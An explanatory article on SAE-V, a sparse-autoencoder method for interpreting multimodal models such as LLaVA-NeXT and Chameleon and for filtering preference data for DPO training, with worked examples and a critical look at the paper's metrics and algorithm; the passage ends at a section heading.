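# SAE-V: sparse autoencoders for interpreting and aligning multimodal models

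## What is SAE-V, and what problem was it built to solve?

SAE-V, short for "sparse autoencoder with vision", is a method for examining the inner workings of AI models that take both text and images as input, and for choosing their training data. Hantao Lou, Changye Li, Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang of Peking University introduced it in *SAE-V* (2025), which they first posted on 22 February, revised on 17 June and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July.

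The SAE-V paper claims that the method breaks a model's internal activity into units that people can understand, and does so better than the same technique trained on text alone. It also claims that developers can use those units to discard the less useful part of a training set, and that the resulting model reaches "more than 110% performance with less than 50% data". Here, 100% is the model's benchmark score after training on the full dataset.

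Both claims address a problem with multimodal models, which are language models that accept images as well as text. Lou and colleagues argue that adding images makes a model harder to interpret and its training less stable. Poor training data can then lead to biased answers, answers that conflict with the picture, or hallucinations, in which the model describes things that are not there. This is a premise of the paper, not one of its findings.

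### How the models take in images

A language model processes text as tokens, such as words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. To make such a model accept pictures, developers have to turn each picture into vectors of the same kind. The two main models in the SAE-V experiments do this differently.

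LLaVA-NeXT-7B relies on a separate image encoder. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) described the design of the first LLaVA model in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. CLIP, a network OpenAI had already trained to match pictures with their captions, converts the picture into a grid of vectors. A trainable matrix then projects each vector into the space of the language model's word vectors, so the language model can process the picture and the text as one sequence. Liu and colleagues first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the matrix and the language model together while leaving the encoder unchanged.

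LLaVA-NeXT keeps this architecture and takes in four times as many pixels (LLaVA, 2024). In the second stage of training, however, its developers updated the full model, including the image encoder. A later post describes the connector between the encoder and the language model as a small two-layer network, which replaces the original matrix (LLaVA, 2024). The encoder and connector together make up less than 5% of the 7B model's parameters, and the language model makes up the rest. LLaVA-NeXT is available with several base language models. Lou and colleagues use the version built on Mistral-7B, a text-only model, which lets them compare a language model before and after it was adapted to images.

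Meta's Chameleon-7B handles images much as it handles text. As Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) describe in *MoMa*, a learned image tokenizer encodes a 512-by-512-pixel image as 1,024 tokens, each chosen from a codebook of 8,192 entries. These entries and the text tokens belong to a single vocabulary of 65,536 items. One network then learns to predict the next token, whether it stands for text or for part of an image. Researchers call this early fusion because text and images are combined at the first layer.

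The fourth model, Anole-7B, is a variant of Chameleon that can generate images, which Meta's open release of Chameleon cannot do. Chern, Su and colleagues (2024) added this ability in *ANOLE*, using 5,859 training images and about half an hour of computation. They changed only the part of the output layer that scores image tokens, so Anole's hidden states should match Chameleon's for the same input. This matters wherever the two models' SAE-V results differ.

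### What a sparse autoencoder does

The individual numbers in a model's hidden states, called neurons, are hard to interpret because many concepts share them. For example, one neuron may respond strongly to both mobile phones and rulers. A common explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it encodes each concept as a direction, which is a pattern spread over many neurons.

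A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. Researchers train it separately, on hidden states from the model they want to study. It has a dictionary of features, each of which is one direction and ideally stands for one concept, and it rewrites every hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many. The first step is the encoder:

Z = ReLU(W·H + b)

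Here H is the hidden state of one token, a vector of m numbers. W is a matrix with one row for each of the n features, and b is a vector of n offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result, Z, holds n activations, one for each feature, and an activation of zero means that the feature is off. The second step rebuilds the hidden state as a weighted sum of the features f₁ to fₙ:

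Ĥ = Z₁·f₁ + Z₂·f₂ + … + Zₙ·fₙ

Training adjusts W, b and the features so as to minimise a loss with two parts:

L = ‖H − Ĥ‖² + λ·‖Z‖₁

The first part of the training loss is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the original hidden state and the rebuilt one. The second is a chosen constant λ times the L1 norm of Z, which is the sum of the activations. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less exact copy. Lou and colleagues also report L0, the number of features active at once, as a direct measure of sparsity.

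A toy case shows why the second part matters. Suppose hidden states have only two numbers and the model has to represent three concepts: Doberman dogs along the direction f₁ = (1, 0), grass along f₂ = (0, 1) and symmetry along f₃ = (0.6, 0.8). A picture of a symmetrical building produces the hidden state (3, 4). The first number alone is ambiguous, because a Doberman would raise it too. Three units of Doberman plus four of grass rebuild (3, 4) exactly, and so do five units of symmetry. The squared error is zero in both cases, but the activations add up to 7 in the first and 5 in the second. With λ = 0.1 the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single correct feature.

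An encoder that produces this answer could have the rows (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (1, 1) in W and the offsets 0, 0 and −2. For (3, 4), it computes −1, −2 and 5, which ReLU turns into 0, 0 and 5. For the hidden state (2, 0), which contains only the dog, it gives 2, 0 and 0.

SAE-V keeps this architecture, which Lou and colleagues take from a 2023 paper by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. It is trained on a multimodal model's hidden states for documents that mix text and images, rather than for text alone. Each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The dictionaries are much larger than the toy one, with 65,536 features for LLaVA-NeXT and Mistral and 131,072 for Chameleon and Anole. Only around 30,000 features became active in training, so more than half of even the smaller dictionaries went unused.

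Other groups have applied sparse autoencoders to models that handle images. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach et al. (2025) applied them to image encoders such as CLIP and found that changing features there steers the text that a LLaVA model produces. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2025) covers another autoencoder for a LLaVA-NeXT model. The more distinctive part of SAE-V is the use of its features to select preference data.

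### Preference data and the meaning of "alignment"

Preference data consist of prompts with two answers each, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. In multimodal preference data, the prompt includes a picture. For example, a prompt might pair a picture of a dog on a lawn with the question "What is the dog doing?" One answer describes the dog correctly, and the other mentions a ball that is not in the picture. Training should make the model more likely to give answers like the first.

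Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this without a separate reward model, the additional network that earlier methods trained to score answers. For each example it minimises

L = −log σ( β·log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β·log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

where x is the prompt, y⁺ the better answer and y⁻ the worse one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a departure from the frozen copy. In words: the loss falls when the better answer gains probability, relative to the starting point, by a larger factor than the worse answer does. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability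 of the better answer and halves that of the worse, with β = 0.1, the loss drops to about 0.63.

This formula doesn't check whether the label is right or whether either answer relates to the picture. A mislabelled pair pushes the model in the wrong direction, so the choice of examples matters. Before DPO begins, SAE-V ranks the examples, mainly by how closely their text and image content match in the features they activate. Developers then train on the top-ranked examples.

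Lou and colleagues call this process alignment. In AI safety, the word usually means getting a system to pursue the goals people intend and avoid harm. Here it has a narrower sense: preference training whose success they measure on LLaVA-Bench, a set of questions about images. The benchmark has two parts, with 90 questions on 30 images from COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and 60 questions on 24 more varied images (*Multimodal Foundation Models*, 2023). The lay summary of *SAE-V* on the conference website is more ambitious, and presents the method as a response to the difficulty of ensuring that AI systems "behave safely and align with human values". LLaVA-Bench measures how well a model answers questions about images, not whether it refuses dangerous requests or holds any particular values.

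### Why the authors joined interpretation to training

Lou and colleagues built SAE-V because, they argue, researchers have few ways to evaluate methods that start from a model's internal parts, such as sparse autoencoders, beyond the autoencoder's own loss. A low loss shows that the features rebuild the model's hidden states well with few active at a time, but not that the features are useful. Methods that start from a behaviour and look for a way to control it are easier to evaluate. Activation steering, for example, adds a vector to the hidden states to change what the model writes, so researchers can check directly whether the output changed as they wanted.

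They therefore looked for a practical task that would both improve the model and test the features. If ranking training data by its features selects better examples than chance does, the features must carry some information about the data. But this test is indirect, because a filter could work if a feature count tracks something simple, such as an example's length or detail. A higher benchmark score also would not show whether a feature that people label "symmetry" represents symmetry.

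SAE-V comes from PKU-Alignment, a research group at Peking University, and builds on the group's earlier project Align-Anything. That project, from December 2024, trains models on preference data across text, images and other kinds of input, and Ji and Lou are also among its authors. Its dataset has 400,000 preference examples. For their main filtering experiments, Lou and colleagues use the 40,000 in which the prompt combines text with an image and the answer is text.

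Lou and colleagues have released five trained autoencoders. The Hugging Face page for *SAE-V* (2025) lists two ordinary SAEs and three SAE-V models, with their training settings. The code is published in two packages. PKU-Alignment's *SAELens-V* trains and analyses the autoencoders, and its worked example uses the Mistral version of LLaVA-NeXT. TransformerLens-V gives access to the hidden states of multimodal models. According to the paper, the licence for the code and models permits only non-commercial use. An unrelated Ohio State University project on vision models, *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, also uses the label SAE-V for its website.

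## How well do SAE-V's features explain a multimodal model?

In their two main tests of SAE-V's features, Lou and colleagues measured how well a few features at a time can rebuild a model's hidden states and checked whether the features pick out the important parts of a picture. Neither test directly measures whether a feature stands for a single concept. The main evidence for that is a pair of examples on the project's web page.

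### Training the autoencoders

To compare SAE-V with an ordinary SAE, Lou and colleagues drew 100,000 training samples and 10,000 test samples from each of two public datasets. They trained the SAEs on the Pile, a large collection of varied text, and the SAE-V models on Obelics, a collection of web documents that mix text and images. For a given model, both kinds of autoencoder have the same architecture and settings, so they differ mainly in their training data.

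Each autoencoder works on a single layer of one model. Lou and colleagues chose layer 16 of LLaVA-NeXT and Mistral, and layer 8 of Chameleon and Anole. They attribute the difference to the models' architectures but don't explain further. Training ran for 30,000 steps with a batch size of 4,096. Lou and colleagues also tried other dictionary sizes, but the autoencoders still used only around 30,000 features.

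### How many features are active at once

A person can make sense of a hidden state only if few features are active. The table gives L0, the average number of active features.

| Model | Text-only SAE | SAE-V |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 94.5 | 192.5 |
| Chameleon-7B | 24,757.6 | 50.1 |
| Anole-7B | 62.1 | 50.1 |

The text-only SAE failed on Chameleon, activating almost a fifth of its dictionary at once, while SAE-V activated about 50 features. Lou and colleagues suggest that the cause was the image tokens, which were absent from the SAE's training data. This is plausible, because hidden states for image tokens may be quite different from those for text.

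The Anole results do not fit this explanation. Anole's hidden states should match Chameleon's for the same document, and SAE-V's result is indeed 50.1 for both. Yet the text-only SAE activated 62 features on Anole and nearly 25,000 on Chameleon. If unfamiliar image tokens were the whole cause, the SAE should have failed in the same way on both. Something else probably differed between the two runs, in training or testing, and Lou and colleagues do not identify it. The Chameleon figure is therefore weak evidence about text-only SAEs in general.

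On LLaVA-NeXT the pattern reverses, and SAE-V activates about twice as many features as the SAE. Lou and colleagues propose that the extra features respond to the image tokens. They may be right, but the difference in feature count complicates any comparison of accuracy, because an autoencoder that uses more features can usually reconstruct its input more closely. A fairer test would adjust the sparsity penalty until both had the same L0.

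### How well the rebuilt hidden states work

SAE-V had a lower reconstruction loss than the text-only SAE on all three multimodal models. On Chameleon and Anole, the text-only SAE did worse than a baseline that sets all activations to zero.

They then tested whether an autoencoder trained on LLaVA-NeXT also works on Mistral, its text-only base model. They measured loss in three settings: Mistral with text, LLaVA-NeXT with text, and LLaVA-NeXT with text and images. SAE-V had the lowest loss in all three. Two text-only SAEs, one trained on Mistral and one on LLaVA-NeXT, had almost the same loss as each other in each setting. This suggests that learning to process images left Mistral's representation of text at layer 16 largely unchanged, although similar losses do not prove that the two SAEs learned the same features.

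SAE-V surprisingly outperformed the SAEs on text alone, even though the SAEs had trained only on text. Lou and colleagues do not explain this result. SAE-V may simply have used more features per token, as it did in the LLaVA-NeXT comparison above, but they give no L0 for Mistral.

The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper and its project page describe it differently. According to the paper, SAE-V's loss "is 38.3% and 50.6% compared to" the SAE's, on multimodal and text-only models respectively. On the project page, Lou and colleagues write that the loss is 38.3% and 50.6% *lower*. If the SAE's loss were 10 in both cases, SAE-V's would be 3.83 on multimodal models and 5.06 on text-only ones by the paper's wording, but 6.17 and 4.94 by the project page's. The larger gain is on multimodal models in the paper's version, as one would expect from the training data, but on text-only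 models in the project page's version.

It is also somewhat unclear what the graphs measure. If they showed the squared error, as the paper's formula implies, the original hidden state would have a loss of exactly zero. But the graphs include bars for the "Original", and the paper puts the largest relative gap between SAE-V and the original at 67.28%, which could not be calculated if the original's loss were zero.

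The graphs therefore probably show the language model's prediction loss, although the paper does not say so. To measure this, researchers replace the original hidden state with the copy, let the model continue, and record how badly it predicts the next token. Even an untouched model makes some errors, which would explain the "Original" bars. The axes reach about 10 and 14, which also fits prediction loss, since a model that guesses evenly among 32,000 text tokens has a loss of about 10.4 (the natural logarithm of 32,000).

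If the inference is right, the measure is useful because it shows whether the copy keeps the information the model needs. But Lou and colleagues then seem generous in describing SAE-V as "close to the original performance". If the original loss were 2, for example, a gap of 67.28% would raise it to about 3.35, which is equivalent to choosing among roughly 28 equally likely tokens instead of roughly 7.

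### Finding the important parts of a picture

The second test uses ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Lou and colleagues gave the model a picture with a fixed text prompt and used SAE-V to score each patch, or small piece, of the picture. They kept the highest-scoring 75%, 50% or 25% of patches, removed the rest, and measured how often the picture was still classified correctly. They scored the patches in four ways:

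- **L0:** the number of features active on the patch.
- **L1:** the sum of the patch's feature activations.
- **Co-occurrence:** the number of active features that also respond to at least one text token in the prompt.
- **Cosine similarity:** the same features as in co-occurrence, with each one counted according to its cross-modal weight, a score for how similar the text and image tokens that activate it are.

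With 75% or 50% of the patches, accuracy stayed close to that for the full picture under every ranking. With 25%, it stayed near 70% for L0, L1 and cosine similarity. Co-occurrence did less well, but all four rankings beat a random choice of patches. In one example, a photograph of a dog, the L0 ranking removed patches from the edges inwards until almost only the dog was left. (The graph's vertical axis carries the label "Loss Value", but the caption and the text both describe accuracy.)

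These results show that SAE-V's activations carry information about where the main object is. They provide less evidence about what individual features stand for, because L0 and L1 measure only how much activity there is, yet did about as well as cosine similarity. Random choice is also an easy baseline to beat. The main object in an ImageNet photograph is often near the middle, so keeping the central patches might work well too. Lou and colleagues do not report that comparison, or one with the model's original hidden states.

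### Whether each feature has one meaning

A low loss and a short list of active features do not guarantee that each feature stands for one concept. In the toy case from the previous section, the direction (1, 0) stood for Dobermans and (0, 1) for grass. Suppose the two always appear together in the training pictures, in equal amounts, so that a typical hidden state is (1, 1). Two separate features rebuild this state with activations that add up to 2, while a single merged feature, pointing halfway between them, needs an activation of only about 1.41. Training would therefore favour the merged feature, although it mixes two concepts.

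The project page by Lou and colleagues presents two features as evidence that SAE-V's features have clear meanings. Feature 44031 responds strongly to Dobermans in both text and images. Feature 11105 responds to various kinds of symmetry, and the parts of a picture that activate it line up with the symmetrical elements. The second example is more interesting because symmetry is an abstract property that very different objects can share.

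Still, these are two chosen examples from around 30,000 active features. The first version of the paper, from February 2025, contains no systematic labelling of features, no human ratings and no steering experiments. It also gives no count of the features that respond to the same concept in both text and images. That count matters because an autoencoder can learn separate features for the word "dog" and pictures of dogs.

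In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers must test their interpretations of features with controlled experiments. For the Doberman feature, one could raise its activation while the model processes a blank image and see whether the model describes a Doberman. Other groups have run tests of this kind.

### How other groups tested their features

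The closest comparison is *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, which Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) posted three months before SAE-V appeared. The first version of the SAE-V paper does not cite it. Zhang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 131,072 features on layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a model from the same family as the one in the SAE-V experiments.

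Zhang and colleagues labelled the features automatically. For each feature, they found the five images that activated it most and masked everything except the patches responsible. A larger model, LLaVA-OV-72B, then described what the visible patches had in common, such as railway tracks. To check the description, they used a separate program to outline everything in the images that matched it, and measured how much the outline overlapped with the patches that had activated the feature. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the overlap averaged 0.20 across 5,000 features, compared with 0.005 for randomly chosen images. Human experts also checked 60 explanations, with two experts on each, and the consistency score was 0.75.

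An average overlap of 0.20 is well above chance but far from an exact match. Zhang and colleagues note that some descriptions with low overlap still fit the highlighted patches. The score also varied by layer, rising from 0.30 at layer 8 to 0.40 at layer 32 in a smaller check on 100 features. SAE-V's results come from one layer per model and might also differ at other layers.

Steering gave weaker results. Zhang and colleagues showed the model a blank white picture, asked what it could see, and raised the activation of one feature at a time. Only 11 of the 100 object features they tried changed the answer. So a feature can have a sensible description but no visible effect on what the model writes, at least with that prompt.

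Changing a feature was useful in some cases, though not always in a way its label would suggest. The model was asked whether Bolivia covers part of the Amazon Basin "according to the image", and it answered yes, although the map did not show Bolivia. The answer changed when Zhang and colleagues raised a feature that responds to the word "Barcelona" on street signs. They think this feature made the model rely more on text in the picture and less on its general knowledge.

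Pach et al. put more weight on human judgement. Their features are purely visual because they come from image encoders. The researchers scored each feature by how similar the images that activate it are, and tested whether people agreed with the scores. In 1,000 questions, 71 participants compared sets of images from two features and chose the more consistent set. Their choices matched the scores 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6% when the two scores were close and 100% when they were furthest apart.

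Pach et al. also found that when they allowed fewer features to be active at once, the features became more consistent overall, but the autoencoder copied the original vectors less accurately. It captured 74.9% of the variation in those vectors with 50 active features and 31.3% with one. SAE-V's lower reconstruction loss on LLaVA-NeXT, where it also used more features than the SAE, therefore cannot show that its features are easier to interpret.

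Pach et al. also steered a LLaVA model with 100 features. When they raised a feature, its concept appeared in the answer 48.7% of the time. In 42.4% of cases the answer contained the concept and still followed the prompt, compared with 35.8% for a common steering method that does not use an autoencoder. But the effects were not always precise. For example, raising a feature for golden retrievers could produce text about dogs of any kind. SAE-V's Doberman feature might do the same, and the pictures that activate it most would not reveal this.

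Later work has focused on concepts that text and images share. In *VL-SAE*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) designed an autoencoder in which each feature corresponds to a concept represented by a set of similar images and texts. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) write in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* that most methods based on sparse autoencoders still treat textual and visual concepts separately. SAE-V is a partial exception, since it is trained on both text and images and scores its features by how well the two match.

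### Wider doubts about sparse autoencoders

Some of these problems affect sparse autoencoders in general. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues criticise the field for measuring progress with indirect metrics "with unclear practical relevance", and they propose a set of eight different measures. The two main measures in the SAE-V paper, L0 and reconstruction loss, are such indirect metrics.

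SAE-V does not label its features automatically, and doing so would not by itself show how well they explain the model. In automatic labelling, one language model usually writes an explanation of a feature and another scores it. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested four such scores on two language models in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* and found that they do not reflect stable properties of the features. Instead, "pipeline choices" dominate the variation. Comparing a score for SAE-V with one from another paper would therefore mean little unless both groups had used the same procedure. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, proposes methods that avoid written explanations, because using them makes it hard to tell whether the explanation or the feature is poor.

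Features that are easy to interpret may not be useful. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) tested 90 autoencoders on three language models, with five architectures and six levels of sparsity. The researchers ranked the autoencoders by how interpretable their features were and by how well they could steer the model. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of about 0.298, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship. Without ties, this would mean that the rankings put about 65% of pairs of autoencoders in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

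The researchers suspect that the choice of features is part of the problem, since some features are better for steering than others. They propose selecting features by how much each one changes the model's next-token predictions. This is encouraging despite the doubts, because a dictionary could still contain some valuable features even if most have little effect.

For SAE-V, the weak link between interpretability and usefulness means that even clear features would not guarantee a good data filter.

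It is also unclear whether a second training run would produce the same features. An autoencoder starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed, and a different seed can lead to a different dictionary that rebuilds the hidden states about equally well. Lou and colleagues' published settings list one seed, 42, for all five released autoencoders, and the first version of the paper reports no repeat runs. A second run might produce another Doberman feature or divide up dog breeds differently. Such differences would affect the data filter as well as the labels, because the filter gives every feature its own weight and ranks the training examples by the sum of those weights.

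## How does SAE-V decide which training examples to keep?

SAE-V ranks a preference example highly if it activates features that respond to similar content in text and in images. For example, if a photograph of a Doberman is paired with the question "What breed is this dog?", the words and the picture should activate some of the same features. The question "What is 7 times 8?" has little in common with the picture. Lou and colleagues call examples of the first kind "modality-fused" and regard them as better training data.

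The developer chooses the cut-off. Keeping the top 20% of the 40,000 examples in the main experiments, for instance, leaves 8,000 for DPO training.

### The cosine filter, step by step

Algorithm 1 in the first version of the paper describes the main filter, which has three stages. The first stage samples 1,000 examples and runs them through the multimodal model. SAE-V then encodes the hidden states from its layer. For each feature, the algorithm records the hidden state of every token where the feature's activation is above 1.

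The second stage gives each feature a cross-modal weight. From the recorded tokens, it takes the five text tokens and the five image tokens with the highest activations. It pairs the strongest text token with the strongest image token, the second strongest with the second strongest, and so on. The weight is the average cosine similarity of the pairs:

w = (1/5)·( cos(t₁, v₁) + … + cos(t₅, v₅) ), where cos(t, v) = t·v / (‖t‖·‖v‖)

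Here t₁ to t₅ are the hidden states of the text tokens, and v₁ to v₅ are those of the image tokens. Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

For example, a feature might have two pairs of text and image tokens, with two numbers in each token's hidden state. The first pair is the strongest text token, (1, 0), and the strongest image token, (0.6, 0.8), and their similarity is 0.6. The second pair, (0, 1) and (0, 2), has a similarity of 1.0 because both point the same way, even though their lengths differ. The feature's weight is the average of the two similarities, 0.8.

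In the third stage, the algorithm runs the whole dataset through the model. A feature counts as active in an example if its activation is above 1 on at least one token. The example's score is the sum of the weights of its active features, and each feature counts once, no matter how many tokens activate it.

### Two simpler filters

Lou and colleagues also tested two filters that don't use weights. The L0 filter counts the features active anywhere in an example. The co-occurrence filter counts only those active on at least one text token and at least one image token.

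The filters can select different examples. Suppose example A activates two features, weighted 0.8 and 0.3, each on both text and image tokens. Example B activates six features, each weighted 0.25, but only one is active on both kinds of token. The other five still have positive weights because the weights come from the 1,000 sampled examples, where these features were active on both.

| Scoring rule | Example A | Example B | Ranked first |
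|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine filter (sum of weights) | 1.1 | 1.5 | B |
| L0 filter | 2 | 6 | B |
| Co-occurrence filter | 2 | 1 | A |
| Average weight, at equal activations | 0.55 | 0.25 | A |

### Sum or average?

Example B scores higher under the cosine filter because it has more features, even though each has a lower weight than either of A's. Long answers and crowded pictures can activate more features, so they may score higher regardless of how well text and image match. On LLaVA-NeXT, SAE-V activates about 192 features per token, and each example contains many tokens. Even if the threshold of 1 removes many of these activations, the sum may still include many features. If most weights are similar, the cosine filter will rank examples much as the L0 filter does. Comparing the scores with the length of each example would be an easy way to check for this, but the first version of the paper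 does not include that comparison.

The last row of the table is there because the paper describes the score in two ways. Algorithm 1 uses a sum. The overview diagram by Lou and colleagues instead shows an average in which each feature's weight counts in proportion to its activation:

S = (w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ) / (x₁ + … + xₖ)

Here x₁ to xₖ are the activations of the "Top-k Features", so this version also leaves out the weaker ones. The caption calls the result a "weighted average". The diagram shows a score of 0.95, which is plausible for an average but would be low for a sum over many features with weights like those above. An average removes the advantage of having many features. The drawback is that an example with one feature weighted 0.9 would score higher than an example with a hundred features weighted 0.8.

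In the image patch test, the cosine score counted only features that were active on both text and image tokens. If the data filter had the same condition, A would still score 1.1, but B would drop to 0.25. Lou and colleagues describe the patch score as consistent with Algorithm 1, which has no such condition. They cite Algorithm 1 for the training experiments, so they probably used the plain sum there, but anyone repeating the work would have to confirm this with them.

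### Other gaps in the description

The test for whether a feature is active does not work as printed. It takes the dot product of a token's list of activations and the feature's direction, then checks whether the result is above 1. But according to the settings that Lou and colleagues published with the models, the list has 65,536 or 131,072 numbers, one per feature, while the direction has 4,096, and vectors of different lengths have no dot product. The intended test is probably whether the feature's own activation is above the threshold, which is what the simplest patch algorithm checks.

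The paper gives no reason for pairing tokens by rank, and this choice can greatly affect the weight. Suppose slightly different activations had reversed the order of the two image tokens in the small case above. The text token (1, 0) would then pair with (0, 2), for a similarity of 0, and (0, 1) would pair with (0.6, 0.8), for a similarity of 0.8. The weight would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 with the same four tokens. Averaging the similarities of all four possible pairs would give 0.6 in either order.

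The algorithm doesn't require the top five image tokens to come from different examples, so they may be neighbouring patches of a single photograph. It also compares complete hidden states, so two tokens can be similar because of content unrelated to the feature. A high weight is therefore only rough evidence that a feature means the same thing in text and in images.

Lou and colleagues also don't say what they do when a feature has too few tokens of one kind, such as five text tokens but only two image tokens. Every weight starts at zero, so a feature that responds only to text in the sample presumably keeps a weight of zero. Their choice could affect many rare features, because the sample contains only 2.5% of the 40,000 examples.

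Rare features are also the least stable. Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute retrained autoencoders with different seeds and different mixtures of images and text. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* reports that rare, specific concepts were likely to change drastically, unlike common ones.

Lou and colleagues list an image vocabulary of 64 tokens in their published settings, which is puzzling because Chameleon's has 8,192 entries and LLaVA-NeXT has no fixed image vocabulary. The discrepancy may be harmless, because the algorithm uses the vocabularies only to tell text tokens from image tokens.

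PKU-Alignment's README for the released code, SAELens-V, does not resolve these questions. It includes commands for preparing a dataset and training an autoencoder, but none for computing cross-modal weights or filtering preference data.

### What the score leaves out

DPO trains a model on the contrast between a better and a worse answer, but Algorithm 1 gives each example a single score without comparing the two. Lou and colleagues define an example only as a set of text and image tokens, and they don't specify whether the text includes both answers, only the better one, or neither.

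The filter would miss something different under each option. If it uses only the prompt, the answers don't affect the score, so a mislabelled pair ranks as high as a correct one. If it uses both answers, swapping the labels should change the score little, because the input text is the same. If it uses only the better answer, the score may partly reflect how well that answer fits the picture, but not whether the other answer fits it worse.

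Even in the last case, the cosine filter could raise an example's score because of a mistake. For the picture of a dog on a lawn, an annotator might prefer the answer that mentions a ball that is not there. If the word "ball" activated a feature with a weight of 0.6 in the sample, the example's score would rise by 0.6. The co-occurrence filter would add nothing unless part of the picture activated the same feature. A filter designed for preference data could instead score the picture with each answer separately and use the difference.

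The filters may still pick up links that are not obvious from the words alone, because a token's hidden state also carries information from earlier tokens. If the picture comes first, the word "it" in "What is it doing?" could activate a dog feature.

### Why overlap between text and images might matter

The case for the filter rests on the modality gap, which is the tendency of models to represent text and images differently even when the content is the same. *Fill the Gap* (2025) examines models that place both in one shared space, such as CLIP, and reports that the two are still not fully aligned, even in recent models. Shen and colleagues, who built the VL-SAE autoencoder, credit the alignment of text and image representations for models' strong ability to reason across the two. If they are right, examples that tie text and images closely together could be especially useful for training.

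The gap also affects performance. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced concepts in text questions with images of the same things, and accuracy fell in every model tested. The loss was 13.5 percentage points with one image and around 20 with more. Longer input changed accuracy by at most one point, so it doesn't explain the loss.

But a gap in performance need not come from a lack of shared features. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) covers a related case, in which models receive text as an image of the words. After analysing more than 4,000 errors, the researchers concluded that the gap arose mainly because models reason less in this mode, not because they misread the image. They closed it by training models on image inputs paired with reasoning written for the text version. The benefit seems to have come from the reasoning in the answers, which SAE-V's score does not measure.

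Lou and colleagues acknowledge this weak point in their limitations, writing that the theory behind SAE-V, including how image-text similarity relates to model performance, "is not fully revealed".

Measuring overlap through a sparse autoencoder has a further difficulty. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that standard autoencoders tend to learn split dictionaries, in which many features respond only to text or only to images. This happened with four models that encode both text and images, including CLIP. Many more features responded to both in an alternative design that uses matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time to account for what the earlier ones missed.

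SAE-V's scores would be distorted if the autoencoder had separate text and image features for the same concept. If one feature stands for the word "dog" and another for pictures of dogs, neither has both text and image tokens, so both would have a weight of zero. Neither feature would then add to the score of an example whose text and picture are both about a dog. The example could score low because of how the autoencoder divided the concept, even if it was a good training example.

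*Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) looks for the source of such splits in the models themselves. The researchers trained separate autoencoders on text and on images, with 8,192 features each, and compared the directions of features that tend to be active together. As the title indicates, these directions can differ, whereas they would be almost identical if a model represented each concept the same way in text and images.

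Using a later layer might give more features a meaningful weight. SAE-V's layer in LLaVA-NeXT is only about halfway through the model. The README for *multimodal saes*, a code package for training autoencoders on LLaVA-NeXT, describes text and image representations as "quite disjoint" but increasingly shared in deeper layers.

Some useful content may also belong to only one modality. *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Modality Dominance Score, which measures how far each CLIP feature belongs to text or to images. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, an anonymous conference submission, applies a score of the same name and suggests that some of the gap between modalities may be necessary, because visual texture and the tone of a text have no close equivalent in the other modality. A question about the brushwork in a painting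 could be a valuable training example, but the features most important for answering it might have low cross-modal weights.

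## Does training on the filtered data give a better model?

Lou and colleagues found that models trained on examples chosen by SAE-V nearly always scored higher than models trained on the same number of random examples. This is reasonable evidence that the filters work better than random selection on their benchmark. The evidence is weaker for the headline claim that training on less than half of the data improves performance by more than 10% over training on the full dataset. That claim relies on the best results from many runs, and some of the percentages are inconsistent.

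### The training runs

The main experiment uses LLaVA-NeXT-7B and the 40,000 text-and-image examples from Align-Anything. Lou and colleagues ranked the examples with each filter, then used DPO to train the model on increasingly large shares from the top of each ranking. As a control, they trained it on random selections of the same size.

They repeated the experiment with Chameleon-7B, and again with Chameleon on RLAIF-V, a preference dataset in which AI models judged the answers. They chose Chameleon, the weaker model, for the second dataset because most datasets fail to improve LLaVA-NeXT any further. All the results below come from the first version of the paper. The June 2025 revision appears to add a test on another dataset, MMInstruct.

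Each run sets aside a tenth of its data for validation and goes through the rest three times. If the DPO runs used eight GPUs, as the autoencoder training did, the published settings imply that each update uses 256 examples. Training on the full dataset would then take about 420 updates, and training on a 20% share would take about 84.

A smaller share thus means less training as well as different data. If DPO starts to harm the model after a certain number of updates, a small share could beat the full dataset even if the filter were poor. Lou and colleagues attribute the decline at larger shares to low-quality examples, but too much training could produce a similar curve. This problem affects the comparison with the full-data score but not the one with the random control, where both models get the same number of updates.

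### How LLaVA-Bench produces a score

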